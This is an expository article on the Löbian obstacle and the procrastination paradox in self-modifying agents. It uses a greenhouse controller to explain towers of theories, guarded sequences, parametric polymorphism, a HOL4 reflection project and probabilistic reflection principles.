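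The theory in this example is inconsistent, so the agent's bad behavior is perhaps unsurprising. A designer might avoid the contradiction by giving each version of the agent a different theory, which proves the soundness of the next version's theory but not its own. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) reports a theorem of Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Yudkowsky's note among the results of a workshop held that December.

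A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all its axioms are true. The standard model of PA consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also contains "numbers" larger than all of these. A consistent theory can have only nonstandard models, in which case some of its theorems are false of the ordinary numbers.

The button shows why this happens. Suppose the agent on day i reasons in the theory T<sub>i</sub> and presses the button unless it can prove that some later agent will press it. It knows that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof in T<sub>i+1</sub> that a later agent will. Since T<sub>i</sub> proves the soundness of T<sub>i+1</sub>, the agent concludes that someone will press the button after today, and it waits. The agent on every other day reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each theory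 proves that someone will. This theorem can still be true in a nonstandard model, where the press happens on a "day" after every ordinary day.

The sequence avoids the contradiction but does not prevent the delay. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) found that sound theories can support a weaker kind of trust. This trust is enough for goals such as "do not destroy the world", but not for the goal that somebody eventually presses a button.

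### Why a last step helps

A discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the mistake to a missing base case. A proof by induction needs a starting point as well as a rule that leads from one case to the next. The agent has only the rule that waiting today is fine if its successor's reasoning is right. The successor's reasoning depends on the next successor in the same way, so nothing in the chain establishes that someone will act.

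If the agent knows that there is a last step, it can reason backward from that step. Suppose that the controller has to flush its pipes once in the next three days, on any day, and that each day's version reasons in a sound theory that proves the soundness of the next day's theory, which is possible for a finite chain. On day three, waiting means that the controller never flushes the pipes. A sound theory cannot prove otherwise, so the controller flushes them. On day two, the controller can work out that its successor will do this, so it can safely wait. On day one, it can rely on day two's version in the same way. The controller may wait until the last day, but it will flush the pipes.

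The agent does not need to know when the last step will be. Suppose a leak might destroy the controller, so the probability of a breakdown, P′(∗), is one in a thousand each night, and nobody would flush the pipes afterwards. The left side of condition (2) is now 0.999, while the right side is still 1. The controller cannot use this proof to justify waiting, so it flushes the pipes today.

Discounting has a similar effect. If the agent values a press tomorrow at 0.99 of a press today, the comparison in condition (2) is 0.99 against 1, so the agent presses the button now. According to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to goals on which sufficiently late actions have only a small effect, which might make an optimality result provable. One participant in the discussion doubts that this restriction suits every goal, and asks whether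 a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who answers no cannot accept discounting as a complete answer.

A delay, a risk or a deadline is enough to break the argument, so the paradox can look like a curiosity about infinity. Another participant finds it hard to take seriously for this reason. Infinite situations seem unlikely, and so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems that correct answers may be too much to expect. The reply in the same discussion is that people see at once that the agent has to press the button itself, even in the infinite case. On this view, a formal theory that doesn't give this answer fails to capture how people reason, which is a reason to be less confident in what an AI would conclude from it.

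This reply is reasonable, but a more practical one is that the paradox depends on the agent's model of its future, so it can arise even if the agent's actual lifetime is finite. Software usually runs until somebody stops it, so a designer could easily model the greenhouse controller as a program with no last day and no chance of a breakdown. A controller with that model could put off flushing its pipes every day until someone scrapped it.

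### What ZFC gets right

An agent that reasons in ZFC lacks the soundness schema, so it cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing the button. It falls back on action 1 and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

| Theory shared by parent and successor | Correcting a rounding error | Pressing the button |
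|---|---|---|
| ZFC with its own soundness schema | approves it, but can approve anything else too | waits forever |
| ZFC | refuses | presses now |

In both problems, the agent decides whether to leave the next decision to a successor that acts only on proofs. The two derivations use the same conditions and schema. Any new principle that allows the controller to correct its rounding error might therefore also allow it to put off pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

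ZFC is only partly responsible for this result. The agent presses the button because pressing happens to be its fallback policy. If the fallback were "do nothing", which Fallenstein and Soares suggest as the initial fallback for a cautious agent, the outcome would depend on the suggester. A competent suggester could propose pressing the button, and the proof would be easy because no action can be worth more than 1, but with a useless suggester the agent would never press it. Refusing to trust a successor prevents one kind of bad argument for delay, but it does not ensure that the agent acts.

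### Whether logic is to blame

Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend on detailed properties of formal proofs in first-order logic. Fallenstein and Soares consider the objection that an agent that reasoned in some other way would not have this problem. After all, people trust their own later judgement without contradicting themselves, and few of them reason in a formal system such as ZFC.

They reply that the informal argument about the button involves no axioms or proofs in a formal language, only an agent with enough trust in its successor's reasoning. They add that different formal versions of the argument defeat two separate attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle: the infinite series of theories in Yudkowsky's note, and an approach that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

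A related result in epistemology concerns knowledge instead of action. According to *Self-referential theories* (2020), an idealised machine that knows only truths and is capable of arithmetic, logic and self-reflection cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Lucas, Benacerraf, Reinhardt, Penrose and Putnam argued for versions of this limit. Timothy Carlson later proved Reinhardt's conjecture that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it does not know which code. This exception is of little use to the greenhouse controller, which can read its own disk and must examine its successor's code to prove statement (6).

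The reply is stronger for the procrastination paradox than for the Löbian obstacle. The button argument shows that too much trust puts many kinds of reasoner, not only those that demand proof, at risk of endless delay. It does not show that every reasoner that avoids this risk must refuse to correct a rounding error. Demski notes Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although Armstrong did not show that such agents approve successors like themselves. The knowledge result doesn't settle the matter either, since it too concerns machines that reason by logic and arithmetic. The refusal may well be limited to agents that demand proof.

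## Repairs within formal logic

An agent that demands proof can avoid the Löbian obstacle if its successor reasons in a different theory. Löb's theorem stops a theory from proving its own soundness schema, but one theory can prove the schema for another, as ZFC does for PA. Logicians have found several ways to supply each successor with a suitable theory, but each has a drawback for the agent.

### A tower of theories

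The simplest construction in Fallenstein and Soares begins with ZFC as T<sub>0</sub>. T<sub>1</sub> is ZFC plus the soundness schema for T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> is T<sub>1</sub> plus the soundness schema for T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. All these theories are consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it already satisfy every axiom of ZFC. Set theorists usually make the same assumption when proving that ZFC is consistent.

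A controller that starts by reasoning in T<sub>7</sub> can correct its rounding error. It installs a program that reasons in T<sub>6</sub>, and the derivation is valid because T<sub>7</sub> proves the soundness schema for T<sub>6</sub>. That program can approve a successor that reasons in T<sub>5</sub>. After seven rewrites the controller reasons in ZFC and cannot use the derivation again.

The controller uses up a level even when it has no other reason to change its code. It can approve a slightly weaker copy of itself but not an exact one, because an exact copy would reason in T<sub>7</sub>, and T<sub>7</sub> cannot prove its own soundness. If the controller needed to prove its successor sound every night, it would run out of levels after a week.

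A taller tower only delays the point at which the agent runs out of levels. The example in Kumar and Fallenstein starts at T<sub>100</sub>. A designer could even start above all the finite levels, with a theory that proves every T<sub>n</sub> sound, but the first successor must have a particular finite level, say a million, which leaves a million rewrites. Logicians can continue the tower through infinite levels labeled with ordinals, but a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the number of rewrites is finite from any starting level.

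The controller can also prove fewer theorems after each step down. In a tower that starts from PA instead of ZFC, for example, PA proves that for each Goodstein sequence, it has a proof that the sequence reaches 0, but it cannot prove that they all do. The theory one level up can, because it adds the premise that whatever PA proves is true. A controller that steps down to PA can therefore no longer approve the program that opens the valve at the end of a Goodstein sequence.

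The tower cannot be replaced with a ring in which two greenhouse controllers approve each other's updates indefinitely, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. Suppose theory A proves that B is consistent, and B proves that A is. If A were inconsistent, B could prove that it was, so B would be inconsistent too. A can prove this implication, and it also proves that B is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, A is therefore inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to a ring of any length.

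### An endless sequence

The other option is a tower with no bottom, in which T<sub>n</sub> consists of PA plus the soundness schema for T<sub>n+1</sub>, for every natural number n. The controller starts in T<sub>0</sub>, its successor reasons in T<sub>1</sub>, and there is always a next theory.

The definition looks circular, since T<sub>0</sub> refers to T<sub>1</sub>, which refers to T<sub>2</sub>, and no theory comes first. The circularity is harmless. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote up a result of Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind. The trouble is that the theories are inconsistent, and the proof is short:

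1. Suppose somebody has a proof of 0 = 1 in T<sub>0</sub>.
2. Raise every index in the proof by one. Each axiom of T<sub>0</sub> becomes an axiom of T<sub>1</sub>, and the conclusion 0 = 1 stays the same because it contains no index. The result is a proof of 0 = 1 in T<sub>1</sub>.
3. T<sub>0</sub> contains the statement "if T<sub>1</sub> proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so T<sub>1</sub> has no such proof. The proof in step 1 therefore cannot exist.

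T<sub>0</sub> is strong enough to carry out all three steps itself, so it proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. The same argument works for every other theory in the sequence.

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to block step 2, which he and Yudkowsky published in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. It puts a condition, or guard, in front of the schema. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The new theories are

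$$T_n := \mathrm{PA} + \big\{\,\psi(n) \rightarrow (\Box_{T_{n+1}}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi)\ \text{ for every formula } \varphi\,\big\}$$

For any particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n is not such a code. This removes the guard, so T<sub>n</sub> still proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is sound. But raising the indices in an arbitrary proof also changes the guards, and T<sub>0</sub> would need to prove that they all still hold. This would amount to proving that ZF is consistent, which PA cannot do. The three steps no longer work, and the theories are consistent.

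A controller can now approve an endless sequence of successors, none of which reasons in anything weaker than PA. However, it comes to believe, falsely, that ZF is inconsistent. T<sub>0</sub> proves that if ZF were consistent, all the guards would hold and the old argument would succeed, so by Löb's theorem T<sub>0</sub> proves that ZF is inconsistent. It proves of each particular number that it does not code a contradiction in ZF, but also proves that some number does.

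The controller therefore wrongly believes that its line of trusted successors will end after finitely many steps. If n really were the code of a contradiction, the guard in T<sub>n</sub> would fail and T<sub>n</sub> would reduce to PA, which cannot justify trusting a successor.

A belief about ZF can cause harm even in a controller that waters tomatoes. Suppose somebody proposes that the controller search for a contradiction in ZF and flush the pipes as soon as it finds one. The controller can prove that this plan will get the pipes flushed. But if ZF is consistent, the search never ends and the controller never flushes them.

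Łełyk and Walsh present a very similar sequence due to the logician Albert Visser. The nth theory contains the soundness schema for the next if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, and otherwise contains only basic arithmetic. These theories, too, are consistent but prove false statements. The theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong implies that any such sequence will prove false statements if each theory has the full schema for the next, so to avoid false beliefs, the agent has to trust its successor about fewer statements.

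### Trust in universal statements

Fallenstein gave up the full schema and required only that each theory prove the next one consistent. With ZFC in place of ZF in the guard, the definition is

$$T_n := \mathrm{PA} + \big(\psi(n) \rightarrow \mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\big)$$

where Con(T<sub>n+1</sub>) says that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent. As before, PA can check ψ(n) for each particular n, so T<sub>n</sub> proves Con(T<sub>n+1</sub>).

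The proof that these theories are consistent starts by assuming, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that codes a contradiction. The guard in T<sub>n</sub> fails, so T<sub>n</sub> is just PA. The theory before it is PA plus "PA is consistent", the one before that adds the consistency of this stronger theory, and so on back to T<sub>0</sub>. ZFC can prove that every theory in this finite list is consistent. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T<sub>0</sub> is consistent", or equivalently, "if T<sub>0</sub> is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

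If T<sub>0</sub> were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T<sub>0</sub> is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because if T<sub>n+1</sub> were inconsistent, T<sub>n</sub> would prove both that inconsistency and Con(T<sub>n+1</sub>), and so would be inconsistent itself. Since every Con(T<sub>n+1</sub>) is true, the one axiom that each theory adds to PA is true, so all the theories are sound.

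Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough to trust it on statements of the form "for all ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where ψ is now any property that a computer can decide for given k and ℓ. Suppose T<sub>n+1</sub> proves that the tank does not overflow on any day ℓ. If the tank did overflow on some day, T<sub>n+1</sub>, which contains PA, could also prove this by calculating what happens up to that day, and would therefore be inconsistent. Since T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent, it can also prove, without having the proof itself, that if T<sub>n+1</sub> proves the statement, the statement is true. Fallenstein's own example is the goal "do not destroy the world", assuming that the world is computable and that only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time.

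### Fitting discounted utility to this form

"Never let the tank overflow" is a narrow goal for a controller that is supposed to raise tomatoes. Fallenstein and Soares show that the restricted schema also covers discounted utility. They replace EU(o, a) with a separate utility for each future step t, written EU(o, a, t) and weighted by a discount factor γ<sub>t</sub>. The target theorem becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t)\ \ge\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t)$$

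A computer cannot check this inequality by adding up infinitely many terms. However, the weights have a finite total and each utility lies between 0 and 1, so after any finite number of steps we know the most and the least that either side can still reach. The target theorem is equivalent to

$$\forall m,m'\in\mathbb{N}:\quad \sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t)+\sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\ \ge\ \sum_{t=0}^{m'}\gamma_t\,EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t)$$

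The left side is the action's best case, which is its utility up to step m plus a perfect score at every later step. The right side is the fallback's worst case, which is its utility up to step m′ plus zero at every later step. The action is at least as good as the fallback exactly when its best case is at least as high as the fallback's worst case for every m and m′. The remaining infinite sum doesn't have to be calculated term by term, because it equals the total weight minus the weights already used.

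Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The watering timer yields 0.6 every day, program X yields 0.8 and program Y yields 0.5.

| Days counted | Most that X can be worth | Most that Y can be worth | Least that the timer can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.625 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0.563 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 0.531 | 0.563 |

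After four days, the most Y can be worth is less than the least the timer can be worth. Any of the theories can therefore refute the false claim that Y is at least as good as the timer from those four days alone. No such refutation exists for X, whose best case never falls below 0.8.

"The button is pressed eventually" does not fit because it has the form "there is an ℓ" instead of "for all ℓ". If nobody ever presses the button, no finite calculation can show this. After a thousand days without a press, waiting can still be worth as much as 1, since a press on day 1,001 would fully satisfy the goal. A consistent theory can therefore prove that somebody will press the button when nobody will, just as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed.

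This limitation helps in the button problem. An agent in T<sub>0</sub> cannot infer from its successor's proof that the button will get pressed, so it has no general argument for waiting. If pressing is its fallback, it presses, as the ZFC agent did. Unlike the ZFC agent, it can also approve the corrected rounding error if its utility is discounted. Of the repairs so far, only this one handles both problems correctly without running out.

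This repair has moderate drawbacks. The utilities, the discount factors and their total have to be computable rational numbers, whereas the original derivation needed only a definition of EU. The repair does not help an agent whose goal is for something to happen eventually, no matter when. Fallenstein and Soares state that an analogue of their earlier derivation exists but do not write out the proof.

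The theories become slightly weaker along the sequence, because T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent and T<sub>n+1</sub> cannot prove this about itself. Fallenstein argues that the loss is eventually too small to change the ordinal usually used to measure a theory's strength. The ordinals never increase along the sequence, and they cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA, but had not checked.

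### How far endless trust can go

Logicians had already proved a theorem of this kind. According to Łełyk and Walsh, Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer program could list an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it could, and that the theories could all be sound.

They also found that no such sequence exists if PA can prove the general statement that every theory in it proves the next one consistent. A controller in Fallenstein's sequence can therefore check the next step, and the one after that, but it can never prove that every step holds. Its designers can prove this if they assume that ZFC is consistent.

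Łełyk and Walsh use a scale of increasingly strong forms of consistency to answer whether a better construction could extend the trust to goals like the button. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for all ℓ", or equivalently, if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an ℓ". A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for all k, there is an ℓ", or equivalently, if it proves no false statement of the form "there is a k such that for all ℓ". In each of these statements, a computer must be able to decide the part after the quantifiers.

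| Each theory proves that the next is | The agent can trust its successor on | Can a program list an endless sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | "for all ℓ" | yes, and the theories can be sound |
| 1-consistent | also "there is an ℓ" and "for all k, there is an ℓ" | yes, and the theories can be 1-consistent |
| 2-consistent | also "there is a k such that for all ℓ" | not if the theories are themselves 2-consistent |
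| sound, by the full schema | everything | only if the theories prove falsehoods |

Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh had proved the negative result for 2-consistency. The button agents give a quick argument for it. The agent on day i presses unless T<sub>i</sub> contains a proof that some later agent will press. "Some later agent will press" therefore means that there is a later day k for which no number ℓ codes a proof in T<sub>k</sub> that an agent after day k will press. This statement has the form "there is a k such that for all ℓ". If every theory proved the next one 2-consistent, each agent could trust its successor about this statement and would wait. No agent would ever press, so each theory would have proved a false statement of this form, which a 2-consistent theory cannot do.

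The middle row gives a more hopeful result than one might expect. Suppose each agent searches for a limited time for a proof that some later agent will press, and presses if it has not found one. A computer can decide whether a given agent presses, so that statement has the simpler form "there is an ℓ". A 1-consistent theory proves no false statement of this form. The agents may put off the task, but eventually one of them fails to find a proof in time and presses. The theorem doesn't limit how many days this takes.

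Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether the barrier at 2-consistency disappears if no program has to list the theories. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how the sequence is described in arithmetic. If the description gives each theory's axioms directly, endless sequences exist at every level of the scale. If it gives the code number of a program that lists the axioms, endless sequences also exist, but their definitions have to be more complicated. These sequences are of little use to a self-modifying agent, because if each program computes its successor's axioms from its own, the whole sequence is computable and the original barrier applies.

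The most recent work defines the limit of the approach more precisely, but it does not provide the full schema that Fallenstein and Soares first assumed. Łełyk and Walsh add that the ways of producing endless sequences generally involve self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to build one entirely from natural theories. To use Fallenstein's sequence, for example, a designer would have to give the controller axioms that mention proofs of contradictions in ZFC solely to block an argument about index numbers.

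### Safe for κ steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other repair, parametric polymorphism, lets the agent and its successor reason in the same theory. They add a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) to the language of arithmetic. It stands for some whole number, but no axiom reveals which one. The theory, T<sub>κ</sub>, has one new schema, in which □ means "provable in T<sub>κ</sub>":

$$\kappa>0\ \rightarrow\ \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa)\rightarrow\varphi(\kappa-1)\big)$$

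If T<sub>κ</sub> proves a statement about κ and κ is not 0, an agent can conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1.

Suppose the controller's goal is to keep the valves safe for κ days, starting today. Tonight it may install a program that takes over tomorrow and acts only on proofs in T<sub>κ</sub> that the valves will be safe for κ days from then. The schema lets the controller infer that they will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Adding today gives the κ days it had to prove. If κ is 0, it has nothing to prove. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument in the same theory, so the theory does not have to get weaker with each successor.

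The restriction to κ − 1 keeps the theory consistent. When κ is 0, the schema holds trivially, so all the axioms are true. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is some number n, so that everything T<sub>κ</sub> proves is true for n. When κ is n + 1, the schema requires only that whatever T<sub>κ</sub> proves about κ holds for n, which we have just shown. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ. Löb's theorem does not lead to a contradiction because T<sub>κ</sub> cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, the agent could drop that condition, and the theory would prove the ordinary soundness schema for every statement that does not mention κ.

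Restating the goal as "somebody presses the button within κ days", where κ = 0 means today, also solves the button problem. If κ is 0, waiting fails. Every theorem of T<sub>κ</sub> is true for every value of κ, including 0, so T<sub>κ</sub> cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing.

It is much less clear what an agent would mean by κ. The designers can see that the valves are safe for κ days for any value of κ, and therefore safe forever. The agent cannot reach this conclusion, because its trust in its successor always depends on κ being large enough. It would have to base all its plans on a number that corresponds to nothing in the greenhouse and that it could not learn by observation.

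Kumar and Fallenstein write a later version, model polymorphism, in terms of a tower:

$$T_{\kappa+1}\ \vdash\ \forall n:\ \Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi(n)\rightarrow\varphi(n)$$

The agent reasons about a tower without specifying which level it is on. In Creighton's description, the agent proves an action safe for an arbitrary number of steps rather than for all future cases, and the proof system does not contain the number's value.

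### An attempt to build it in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar tried to carry out this kind of reasoning in HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs in higher-order logic and checks every step. They did this partly because few people had tried to describe a proof-checking system inside itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Fallenstein's concern that researchers who work only on the theory may misjudge what will be difficult to engineer.

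They distinguish "outer HOL", the logic in which they work, from "inner HOL", a description of the same logic as a mathematical object. They wanted to prove in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ. Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. They still had to build a model in which inner statements mean the same as their outer counterparts.

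A simple program can translate an expression such as "the number after x" into inner HOL symbol by symbol. Proving that the translation still refers to the number after x is harder. Fallenstein and Kumar's software does this by building a "certificate theorem" for each expression, starting with its smallest parts and combining the results. It then replays all the user's definitions in order, so that words such as "number" and "after" have the right meaning in the model. If inner HOL proves φ, the earlier theorem implies that φ is true in this model, and the certificate shows that φ is therefore true outside it.

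Because of Gödel's theorem, outer HOL still needs the extra assumption that it has a type, or collection of objects, large enough to contain a model of set theory. Fallenstein and Kumar reduced this to the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, the same assumption as for the tower. Inner HOL cannot reuse the assumption to justify trust in a further copy of itself, so the result corresponds to a single step of the tower. The extension to model polymorphism assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. The model also cannot cover everything, because the large type cannot fit inside itself.

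According to MIRI, the work ran into difficulties that nobody had foreseen from the theory, the most important of which came from HOL's own polymorphism. Polymorphism in this sense means that one definition can apply to many types of object. For example, HOL's single notion of a list covers lists of numbers, lists of truth values and lists of lists. The model has to interpret each of these separately and keep them distinct. Fallenstein and Kumar handle only the finitely many cases that occur in a given statement, and tag each object with its type.

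Their next project, the self-improving Botworld robot, raised the further problem of how the agent should run its suggester. The simplest way was to copy the suggester's code into the agent's program. A more flexible agent would have a command for running any code it received, which matters for self-modification because the agent has to be able to run a new suggester when it receives one. In 2017, researchers were still working out how to define such a command precisely and verify an implementation of it.

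Kumar and Fallenstein's software slowed down so much as definitions accumulated that they began a second version, which treats as many definitions as possible as axioms instead of deriving them. They also want a better form of model polymorphism. The project gives some evidence that the reflection principle works in a real proof checker, but because the robot is unfinished, there is no evidence yet from the project that an agent can use the principle to rewrite itself repeatedly.

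### Changing the logic instead

Weaver, whose paper on rational agency described the machine that may act only on proofs, proposes a different repair. He adds to PA a predicate meaning "assertible" and reasons about it in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Any such system whose arithmetical theorems are true "effectively verifies its own soundness", and Weaver uses this to resolve several of the puzzles about when the machine may act. However, the greenhouse derivation requires that the successor's action actually be at least as good as the timer. A controller that learned only that this claim was assertible would still need a reason to treat it as true.

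A designer could also weaken the arithmetic. Gödel's theorem applies only to theories that contain enough arithmetic, and some theories that do not assume that any two numbers have a product can prove their own consistency. However, they show only that no contradiction follows from a restricted kind of proof, one that cannot freely reuse results already established. Both restrictions would probably be severe for a program that has to reason about source code and expected utilities.

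### Comparing the repairs

None of the main repairs provides reflectively coherent quantified belief, which is the ability to infer "it holds in every case" from "I can prove each case". Weaver's result about the gap between these two statements applies to every consistent theory among the repairs. The problem is especially bad in Herreshoff's theories, which deny a general statement while proving every instance of it.

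Reflective trust requires the controller to specify the same kind of program that it runs itself for an identical greenhouse. Parametric polymorphism comes closest to meeting this requirement, since parent and successor share a theory. With the endless sequences of theories, the controller can specify its own design, but using the next theory in the sequence instead of its own. Naturalistic trust concerns other reasoners, such as the theorem prover in the greenhouse. Each repair works for the prover only if the prover uses a theory that the controller can vouch for, and only for the statements that the repair's schema covers.

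| Repair | Main cost | Indefinitely tiling trust | Quantified belief | Reflective trust | Naturalistic trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower from T<sub>7</sub> down | stops after seven rewrites | no | no | no, only for weaker programs | for provers in lower theories |
| Endless sequence without a guard | inconsistent, so it approves anything | worthless | worthless | worthless | worthless |
| Herreshoff's guarded sequence | false beliefs about ZF and about its own successors | yes | no | nearly, with the next theory | for later theories, but unreliable |
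| Fallenstein's sequence | covers only "for all ℓ" statements | yes, for safety goals and computable discounted utility | no | nearly, with the next theory | for later theories and "for all ℓ" statements |
| Parametric polymorphism | depends on a number κ with no clear meaning | yes, for κ steps | no | yes, for κ steps | only if κ is greater than 0 |

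## Trust by probability instead of proof

People rarely have a proof that their own judgement is sound, but being nearly certain is usually enough for them to trust it. The greenhouse controller could likewise install a successor because it is 99.9% sure that the successor will reason well. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it does not by itself stop the controller from putting off a task forever. It also raises the new problem of how an agent should value actions that it does not expect to take.

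### A language that describes its own probabilities

An agent that has beliefs about its own later beliefs needs a language that can describe the probabilities it assigns, including probabilities of statements about probabilities. Self-reference makes such a language hard to construct. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, a formula True('φ') that holds exactly when φ is true, where 'φ' is the code number of φ. With such a formula, the language could express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction because it would be true if and only if it were not true.

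MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses. One is a tower of languages, each of which can describe truth only in the languages below it. The other lets some sentences be neither true nor false, but then many ordinary statements about the system also lose their truth values. The paper MIRI was announcing, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, takes a third approach. Its language has a symbol for its own probability function, P, but no truth predicate.

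The function P has to be coherent. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains this in terms of models of the agent's axioms. If we give every model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. A contradiction therefore has probability 0 and a theorem has probability 1. P must also satisfy a reflection principle, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

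$$a<P(\varphi)<b\ \Rightarrow\ P\big(a<P(\text{'}\varphi\text{'})<b\big)=1$$

The P applied to 'φ' is the symbol in the agent's language, and the other two are the function itself. If the controller gives rain a probability of 0.7, it is certain that the probability it gives to rain lies between 0.699 and 0.701. The principle also implies a converse:

$$P\big(a\le P(\text{'}\varphi\text{'})\le b\big)>0\ \Rightarrow\ a\le P(\varphi)\le b$$

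If the controller assigns any probability above zero to the claim that its probability for rain is between 0.6 and 0.8 inclusive, then its probability for rain is in that range.

The principle avoids the liar paradox because the first interval is open, meaning it excludes its endpoints. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

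| Probability the agent gives the sentence | What the agent is certain of | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | its probability is below 30%, so the sentence is true | the probability should be 100% |
| 40% | its probability is above 30%, so the sentence is false | the probability should be 0% |
| 30% | its probability is between 29.99% and 30.01% | no contradiction |

When a sentence has a probability of exactly 30%, the principle doesn't settle whether the agent thinks that probability is below 30%, because no open interval that ends at 30% contains 30%. The agent can give a 30% chance to the probability being slightly under 30% and a 70% chance to it being slightly over. If the principle held exactly in both directions, no function P could satisfy it, because the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1" would have a probability below 1 if and only if it had a probability of 1.

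The proof that a suitable P exists treats each coherent function as a point in a space with one dimension for every sentence. It assigns to each point the set of functions that are certain of that point's values in the sense of the reflection principle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some function belongs to its own set, but the proof gives no way to compute that function. Yudkowsky warned at the time that the Löbian obstacle would remain until somebody had a computable version and had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

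### Where Löb's argument breaks

Since P is coherent, it gives 0 = 1 a probability of 0. By the reflection principle, the controller is therefore certain that its own probability for 0 = 1 is below 0.01. This is roughly the probabilistic counterpart of a theory proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent theory.

Armstrong used this fact in 2013 to show that Löb's theorem has no direct counterpart for probabilities. Under such a counterpart, an agent that can prove "if φ has a probability of at least 99%, then φ" could also prove φ. This fails when φ is 0 = 1. The agent can prove that the probability of 0 = 1 is below 99%, so it can trivially prove the conditional, but it can't prove 0 = 1.

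Armstrong also found the step at which Löb's proof fails. Let L be the sentence "if this sentence has a probability of at least 99%, it is safe to drain the tank onto the seedlings". The original proof uses the fact that whatever is provable is provably provable. With probabilities, the agent knows its own confidence only to within a small margin, so it loses a little accuracy with each extra layer of "the probability that the probability is". The agent can show that draining the tank is safe if L has a probability of at least, say, 99.5%, but to prove L it would have to show this for 99%. The margin can be as small as we like, but the proof works only if it is zero.

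Losing Löb's theorem has a drawback, because some results about cooperation depend on it. For example, the theorem implies that two programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will. According to *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, the theorem's failure seemed to rule out a probabilistic version of this "Löbian handshake", until Andrew Critch drew attention to a related lemma that allows a similar handshake without Löb's theorem.

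Armstrong's argument removes a barrier, but it gives the controller no reason to trust anyone. The controller needs to believe something like "if my successor gives a statement a probability of 99%, I should be about 99% sure of it too", and it needs to believe this about statements it has not yet seen. It shouldn't want to believe that every such statement is true, since about one in a hundred should be false.

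### What the agent cannot believe about itself

Christiano's reflection principle is true of the agent, but we stated it from the outside. To use the principle in deciding whether to trust a copy of itself, the agent has to believe it. Let R be the statement "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence". According to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a coherent P that satisfies the principle must give R a probability of 0. Such a P can be certain of its own coherence, but only if it gives the principle a probability of 0.

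The reason is another self-referential sentence. Suppose the agent gives R a probability of 0.1, and let G be the sentence "The conjunction of G and R is less probable than R".

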